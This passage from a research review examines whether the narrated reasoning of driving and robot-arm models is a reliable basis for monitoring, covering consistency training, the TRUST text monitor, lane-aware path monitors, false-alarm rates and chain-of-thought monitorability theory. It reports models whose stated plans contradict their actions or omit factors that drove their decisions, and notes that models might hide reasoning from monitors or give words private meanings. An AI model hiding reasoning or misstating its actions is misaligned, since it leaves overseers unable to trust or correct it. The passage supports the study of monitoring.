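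This is stronger evidence of influence than any consistency score, because the image stays the same and only the words change. But the instructions came from outside the model, and the original problem may remain for text the model writes itself. SimLingo's own commentary describes what the simulator's expert driver did, which the model can often infer from the image. Renz and colleagues also scored only single predictions, so the test doesn't show how well the car follows an instruction over a whole manoeuvre.

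Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning to Action*, trained a robot arm to follow its own text more closely. The text contains numbers for how the gripper should move and turn, whether it should close, and where it should end up in the camera image. The researchers froze the main model and trained only a small network that chooses the action generator's starting noise. For each example, the system produced eight candidate movements and rewarded those that matched the stated movement and were predicted to end in the stated place.

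The part of the model that writes the text was frozen, so agreement between the text and the movements could rise only if the movements changed, not because the model learned to describe what it would have done anyway. The movements could still have improved without the model using the text, since the training text came from the same demonstrations that show the correct movement.

Agreement on the gripper's state rose from 69.8% to 91.8%, and the average position error fell from 0.40 to 0.17 centimetres. Success rates changed much less, rising from 47.5% to 51.8% on VLABench and from 73.5% to 75.5% on RoboCasa, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. With about 500 attempts per figure, both increases in success could be due to chance.

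Zhang and colleagues also had a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol, correct the arm's text during two difficult tasks.

| Task | Before agreement training: own text | Corrected text | After agreement training: own text | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a flower | 24% | 52% | 26% | 66% |
| Handling a chemistry tube | 22% | 40% | 30% | 52% |

The corrections helped both before and after the training, so the text evidently influenced the arm from the start. On the flower task they helped by 12 points more after the training, and on the tube task by 4 points more, but with 50 attempts per condition these differences could be due to chance. As in the test with ECoT, the corrected text also specified the movement itself.

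### What agreement is worth to an observer

Training that raises consistency from 0.62 to 0.85 makes the text a better forecast of what the car will do, even if the text still has no effect on how the car drives. A pedestrian about to step in front of the car wants to know whether it will stop. For them, "slow down" is useful if the car then slows down, whether or not the sentence caused it.

The forecast is reliable only in conditions like those where researchers measured the agreement between text and path. If the two agree because both follow from familiar images, they may disagree in an unfamiliar scene, when an observer most needs the warning. In Foutter and colleagues' hazard scenes, the model trained on path accuracy wrote that it would slow down and then sped up, and Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without braking. Checking the text against the path while the car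 is driving could catch contradictions like these, but not a wrong reason given for the right manoeuvre.

Agreement between the text and the car's path is also not enough for an engineer who corrects "keep speed" to "slow down", or for an investigator who reads the text after a crash to find out why the car braked. Both need the path to depend on the text. The consistency reward gives them little assurance of this, because it never tests the stated reason.

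## Narration as a warning signal for people and automatic monitors

A person or a monitor reading a model's text can look for several kinds of failure. The text may misdescribe the scene, for example by placing a stopped van in the car's lane when the van is in the next one. It may describe the scene correctly but propose the wrong action, such as keeping speed at a green light while the vehicle ahead is braking. Or it may propose a sensible action that doesn't match the model's path.

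Yu and colleagues counted these failures in their 150 pairs of text and path from Alpamayo 1.5. In 43 pairs, the text included a claim about the scene that the images didn't support. In 7 it proposed something unsafe, and in 6 its reasoning was incoherent. Six texts had two of these faults, so 50 texts in total were unusable. In 26 of the remaining 100 pairs, the path didn't match what the text proposed.

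The text was best on routine driving. It passed in 61 of 75 lane-keeping cases, but in only 16 of 42 lane-changing cases and 3 of 8 yielding cases. The text was therefore worst in some of the situations where a warning would be most useful.

A hazard that the text never mentions is harder to catch. If a child is standing at the kerb and the text describes only the car keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead, the text may be true and match what the car does. To notice the omission, a monitor has to check the road as well. In tests by Cercola and colleagues, Alpamayo 1.5's text called for slowing or stopping in only 55% of the cases that needed it. In the other 45%, the text either left out the hazard or mentioned it but not as a reason to slow down.

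### A monitor that judges the text

Karnik and colleagues built TRUST, a monitor that checks for false descriptions and wrong actions while Alpamayo 1.5 is still writing. TRUST is a separate vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. It receives the same camera images as Alpamayo and the text written so far. After each token, it estimates the probability that the finished text will be correct, and it flags the text if the estimate falls below a threshold.

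To train TRUST, the researchers had Alpamayo write six texts for each scene and kept the scenes in which the texts contradicted each other. A larger model, Claude Opus 5, then checked each text against the images and accepted it only if the images supported every claim and the proposed action was appropriate. Because the same images often came with both right and wrong texts, TRUST had to learn to use the words as well as the images.

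On 730 texts from new scenes, TRUST flagged 86.4% of the texts that the judge labeled wrong and 10.3% of those it labeled right. But TRUST was trained on this judge's labels, so it may have learned the judge's mistakes too. When a different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, judged a random sample of 100 scenes, TRUST flagged 71.2% of the texts labeled wrong.

The judge could also answer "unclear", and the researchers dropped those texts, although a monitor on the road would have to assess them. Many probably concern movement, because the judge saw images from a single moment and was told not to accept claims such as "a car is merging" unless the geometry made them obvious. The reported accuracy may therefore be a poor measure of how well TRUST handles cars that cut in.

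TRUST can catch some omissions, because the judge rejects a text if it omits something that makes the proposed action wrong. But the judge isn't given the path, so it can't detect when a car doesn't take the action its text proposes.

### How many alarms are right

How useful an alarm is also depends on how often the text is wrong. In the test, 24.1% of the texts were wrong. The table shows what would happen to 1,000 texts if 24.1% or 1% were wrong and TRUST kept the same accuracy.

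| | 24.1% of texts wrong | 1% of texts wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong texts | 241 | 10 |
| Wrong texts that TRUST flags | 208 | 9 |
| Right texts that TRUST flags | 78 | 102 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 73% | 8% |

At the lower rate, the monitor still catches most of the wrong texts, but more than nine in ten alarms are false because correct texts far outnumber wrong ones. For half the alarms to be true, TRUST would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of the correct texts instead of 10.3%.

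The 24.1% comes from scenes chosen because Alpamayo contradicted itself, so it is not an error rate for ordinary driving. That rate may still be well above 1%, since Yu and colleagues found a third of the texts unusable in scenes they chose for variety. The false alarm rate could also be lower on easy roads, where correct texts are easier to recognise.

If a model wrote ten texts a second and TRUST wrongly flagged 10.3% of them, it would raise about one false alarm per second on average, although the alarms would tend to cluster because successive texts are similar. No safety driver could respond to each one, and a car that braked every time would endanger the vehicles behind it.

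Responding to an alarm from a monitor like this needs to take little time or effort. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if the system can ask the model for another answer.

### Correcting the text

Karnik and colleagues chose a response of this kind. When TRUST flags an unfinished text, it scores the ten most likely next tokens and raises the probability of those that lead towards a correct text. In one scene, all six of Alpamayo's original texts were wrong, and the example they show was a plan to nudge left around a stopped vehicle that did not exist. With TRUST's corrections, all six were right, and the plan was to stop at the stop sign ahead.

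TRUST raised the share of correct texts among the 730 from 75.9% to 90.0%. It corrected 76.1% of the wrong texts and made 5.6% of the right ones wrong. Here too the result depends on the error rate. If only 10 texts in 1,000 were wrong, the same percentages would mean about 8 corrected and 55 made wrong.

The researchers then let the corrected model drive in 888 simulated clips. In 300 of them, the uncorrected car had strayed more than 30 metres from the recorded driver's path. On these hard clips, the corrections cut collisions from 46 (15.33%) to 32 (10.67%). Over all 888 clips, collisions fell only from 144 (16.22%) to 136 (15.32%), which is not a significant change. In the other 588 clips, collisions rose from 98 to 104.

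Choosing clips in which the uncorrected car did badly can make any second attempt look better, because some of those runs were just unlucky. That probably doesn't explain the drop in collisions. The researchers also had Alpamayo write four complete texts and used the one that TRUST rated highest. On the same hard clips, this brought the path closer to the recorded one but left the collision rate at 15.33%.

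The corrected car may have become more cautious rather than better informed. On the hard clips, statements about braking rose from 2,701 to 6,066, and the car's average excess over the recorded driver's speed fell from 2.57 to 2.27 metres per second. Comparing the car with a model that simply wrote "slow down" more often would show how much the accuracy of the text contributed.

The corrections increase inference time by about 81%, to 2.3 seconds per step on an H100 processor. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 14 metres in the extra second.

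On the robot-arm model DeepThinkVLA, the corrections improved the text without improving the actions. The share of correct statements rose from 69.3% to 90.2% for what the gripper was holding and from 68.8% to 85.9% for the next action. Task success went from 78.9% to 78.3% over 1,509 attempts, as the corrections turned 68 failures into successes and 77 successes into failures. This fits the earlier finding that the arm's fingers rarely carry out the action described in its text.

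### Checking the path against the text

Yu and colleagues built monitors for the failure that TRUST can't see. They tested them on the 100 pairs with usable text.

The simplest monitor, a reconstruction of the label comparison used in NVIDIA's consistency reward, caught only 9 of the 26 mismatches. The reconstruction may differ from the original, but if NVIDIA's own rules are this inaccurate, training has often rewarded the wrong attempts.

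The better monitors give a language model the text, the path's coordinates and the path's position relative to the lane. The lane position matters most on bends, and adding it cut false flags from 15 to 4 with Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge. The table compares the label monitor with the lane-aware monitor under four judges.

| Monitor or judge | Mismatches caught (of 26) | Matching pairs flagged (of 74) | Median time per check |
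|---|---|---|---|
| Label comparison | 9 | 13 | 0.002 s |
| Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.10 s |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 30.5 s |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 3.75 s |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | Not measured |

Among the judges that Yu and colleagues timed, Jev 1.14 was the only one fast enough to check every path, but it also raised the most false alarms, flagging almost a third of the matching pairs. It is fast because it returns a probability for each of a few fixed answers without writing any text. The slowest judge would finish long after the car had driven the path, which covers only 6.4 seconds.

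Waiting for a second flag before raising an alarm reduces false alarms. Alpamayo replans every tenth of a second, so a bad path may be replaced before the car has driven much of it. When Qwen3.5-4B had to flag two paths in a row, the share of flags that were right rose from 58% to 88%, but the share of mismatches it caught fell from 88% to 60%.

A mismatch between an agent's text and its path is a sign of danger, but not a reliable one. Of the 26 paths that didn't match their text, 7 were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 that did. The lane-aware monitor flagged those 7 unsafe mismatches whichever judge it used. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths, because many mismatches are harmless. For example, a car may only slow down after writing that it will stop.

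These results cover only 9 of the 17 unsafe paths among the 150 pairs, because people had already rejected the text that came with the other 8. On the road, software would have to screen the text first. A system could use a monitor like TRUST to check the text and a lane-aware monitor to check the path, but each would add false alarms and delay.

### Choosing an action that matches the plan

A robot can also use its text to choose between possible movements. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) starts from a model that writes a plan such as "pick up the soup" before it moves. The model then proposes ten sequences of movements for that step, and a simulator predicts how each would end. GPT-4o compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence whose image matches.

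The method raised success by 8% on familiar tasks in simulation. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it did up to 15% better than earlier methods. In the hardest visual test, which changed the camera position and background, it completed 45% of attempts, more than 17% better than the next-best method. The model's plans were usually right in these tests, and always right on the familiar tasks, so most failures came from movements that didn't follow the plan. In one example, the arm took the cream cheese when the plan named the soup.

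The check does nothing about a wrong plan. If the text names the wrong object, the robot will choose the movement that most reliably picks up that object. The check also can't help if all ten proposals are bad.

The simulator in these tests was a copy of the robot's own simulated world, so it predicted outcomes far better than a real robot could. Wu and colleagues suggest replacing it with a learned model of the world or a detailed digital copy of the workspace. They report a delay of 347 milliseconds with ten proposals, which is acceptable for an arm at a table, but a car at 50 km/h would travel almost 5 metres in that time. The car's simulator would also have to predict what other road users will do.

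### Monitors that don't read the text

A monitor can also use the actions, the camera images or the model's internal states. Yu and colleagues compared their text-based monitors with two simple alternatives. Among the pairs with usable text, a detector of unusual camera images caught 3 of the 9 unsafe paths and flagged 16 safe ones. A rule that raises an alarm when another road user is within about two seconds' travel caught 4 and flagged 33. The text-based monitor with Claude Opus 5.5 caught 7 and flagged 18. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that more advanced alternatives might do better.

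Park, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories*, trained a small network to predict when a robot arm will fail, using the numbers a robot model computes just before each movement. Their training data recorded only whether each whole attempt succeeded, and most movements in a failed attempt are normal. They therefore trained the network to score the most suspicious moment of a failed attempt higher than the most suspicious moment of a successful one. A second part of the training raises the scores after the point where the attempt seems to go wrong.

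This network scored higher and ran faster than a vision-language model that watched the video and judged at every step whether the attempt had failed. The network's balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged as failures, was 84.3%, and it took a millisecond per step. The vision-language model scored 71.2% and took 2.3 seconds per step. Part of the difference in accuracy may come from the scoring, since a single mistaken "failed" during a successful attempt counted as a false alarm for the vision-language model.

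Neither monitor read narration, because OpenVLA, the robot model in this comparison, writes none. The result shows that internal states can reveal a coming failure quickly, but not that they are better than text. The network needs examples of failed attempts and access to the model's internals, and an operator can't tell from its score what is wrong.

Cercola and colleagues made a more direct comparison on Alpamayo 1.5. To find a signal for when to make the car brake, they tried both the text and a simple detector that reads the model's internal representation of the images. The detector recognised 71% of the hazards, compared with 55% for the text. Accepting an alarm from either one raised this to 87%, because the text sometimes mentioned hazards that the detector missed. It also raised the share of ordinary scenes with a false alarm from 11% to 18%.

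The advantage almost disappeared with a better detector. Adding the text then caught only 0.9 percentage points more hazards and raised false alarms by 16.7 points. The text also doesn't give the distance to the obstacle, which the car needs to brake at the right moment. For automatic braking, the model's internal representation of the images therefore seems more useful than its text. The text is still easier for a person to check, and it can reveal that the model has described a hazard but isn't braking for it.

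### When reasoning has to appear in the text

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons why a model's written reasoning might reveal what it is about to do. The model may tend to write down its reasons even when it doesn't need to, or the task may be too hard to solve without writing them down.

The second reason is that, on a hard enough task, these language models have to write some of their intermediate results in the text. To produce each token, the model passes information through a fixed number of layers, always from earlier to later. A calculation with more steps than there are layers has to continue in the next token, and the model can only carry a late result back to the early layers by writing it down.

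It may leave some of them out, or express them in a form that people don't understand. Korbak and colleagues note that a model could give words private meanings, or write down harmless reasoning while the important part stays hidden. They also note that some dangerous actions don't require much reasoning.

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) states one of these limits mathematically. Reading the text can improve a monitor's predictions about the output only if

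I(output; text | input) > 0

The left side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much the text reveals about the output to someone who already knows the input. If it is zero, a monitor that knows the input gains nothing from the text. A positive value doesn't guarantee that the text helps the monitor detect the property it is looking for. The value can also be positive when the text is only an explanation added afterwards, so a positive value isn't evidence that the model needed the text.

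Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, found such a gap in an experiment on medical diagnosis. They counted the text as necessary if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without it. They measured how often the model was right with and without a particular fact about the patient, such as sex.

In an invented example, the model is right in 50% of attempts when it knows the patient's sex and 40% when it doesn't. At least 10 of every 50 correct diagnoses, or 20%, must then have depended on that fact. If only 1% of the texts behind correct diagnoses give it as a reason, the texts leave out most of its influence. In the actual experiment, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct diagnoses for which text was necessary, and a clinical fact influenced at least 24%. The texts almost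 never mentioned that either fact had influenced the diagnosis.

The model may have needed the text for another part of the problem, such as converting laboratory values, and taken the patient's sex into account without writing about it. Bürger and colleagues expect text to become a reliable guide to a particular factor only when the model needs many consecutive steps to deal with it.

By this standard, driving models rarely need their text. NVIDIA's version without text predicted paths only slightly less accurately, and deleting Alpamayo 1.5's text had little more effect than paraphrasing it. Recognising a red light and braking for it probably takes few enough steps that the model can do them without writing.

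Alpamayo's training weakens the other reason for trusting the text. Korbak and colleagues warn that training a model's reasoning to look a certain way can make that reasoning a less faithful account of how the model decides. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo this way, with a reward that favours the reason a labeller would give, whether or not that reason affected the path.

Text is more likely to be necessary in a scene that takes several steps to interpret. At a construction site, for instance, a worker may be waving cars through a red light while cones close the usual lane. The model would have to work out which signal applies, which lane is open and who has priority. Even then, Bürger and colleagues' result suggests that the model might need the text to find the open lane and still respond, or fail to respond, to a pedestrian the text doesn't mention.

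The robot model CoTinyVLA does need its text, probably because of how its developers trained it. A developer who wants informative narration could therefore try to make a model depend on it, though errors in the text would then affect the model more. Future models may also learn to hide their reasoning from monitors.

### People who read the narration

A person reading the text faces the same false alarms and omissions as an automatic monitor, and has less time to react. At about four words a second, reading the nine words "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" takes a little over two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 31 metres. A safety driver watching the road may well see the pedestrian first. Looking at a screen also takes the driver's eyes off the road.

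Narration could still help the driver know what to expect. Someone who has just read "yield to the cyclist" knows that the car should be slowing down, and may notice sooner if it isn't. But the driver could also wait to intervene after reading this, because the car seems to have detected the cyclist. With Alpamayo 1.5, which sometimes describes an obstacle and then fails to brake for it, waiting could cause a crash.

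*Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) reports research on how people respond to a vehicle's explanations. One study used an automated vehicle as a driving coach, whose driving and instructions were always correct. A later study examined how errors in the explanations affected people's comfort, reliance, satisfaction and driving confidence. It concludes that explanations have to be accurate and suited to the person and the situation to foster trust and reliance.

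More reliance on the vehicle is an improvement only if the vehicle is reliable. None of the four measures shows whether a person takes over in time, and a passenger can feel comfortable in a car that is about to make a mistake. A direct test would give some safety drivers live narration and others none, and then stage failures. In some, the narration would correctly name a hazard but the car would not brake, and in others the narration would omit the hazard. The time each driver took to intervene would show whether narration helps, and slower reactions to the unmentioned hazards would suggest that drivers had come to trust it too much.
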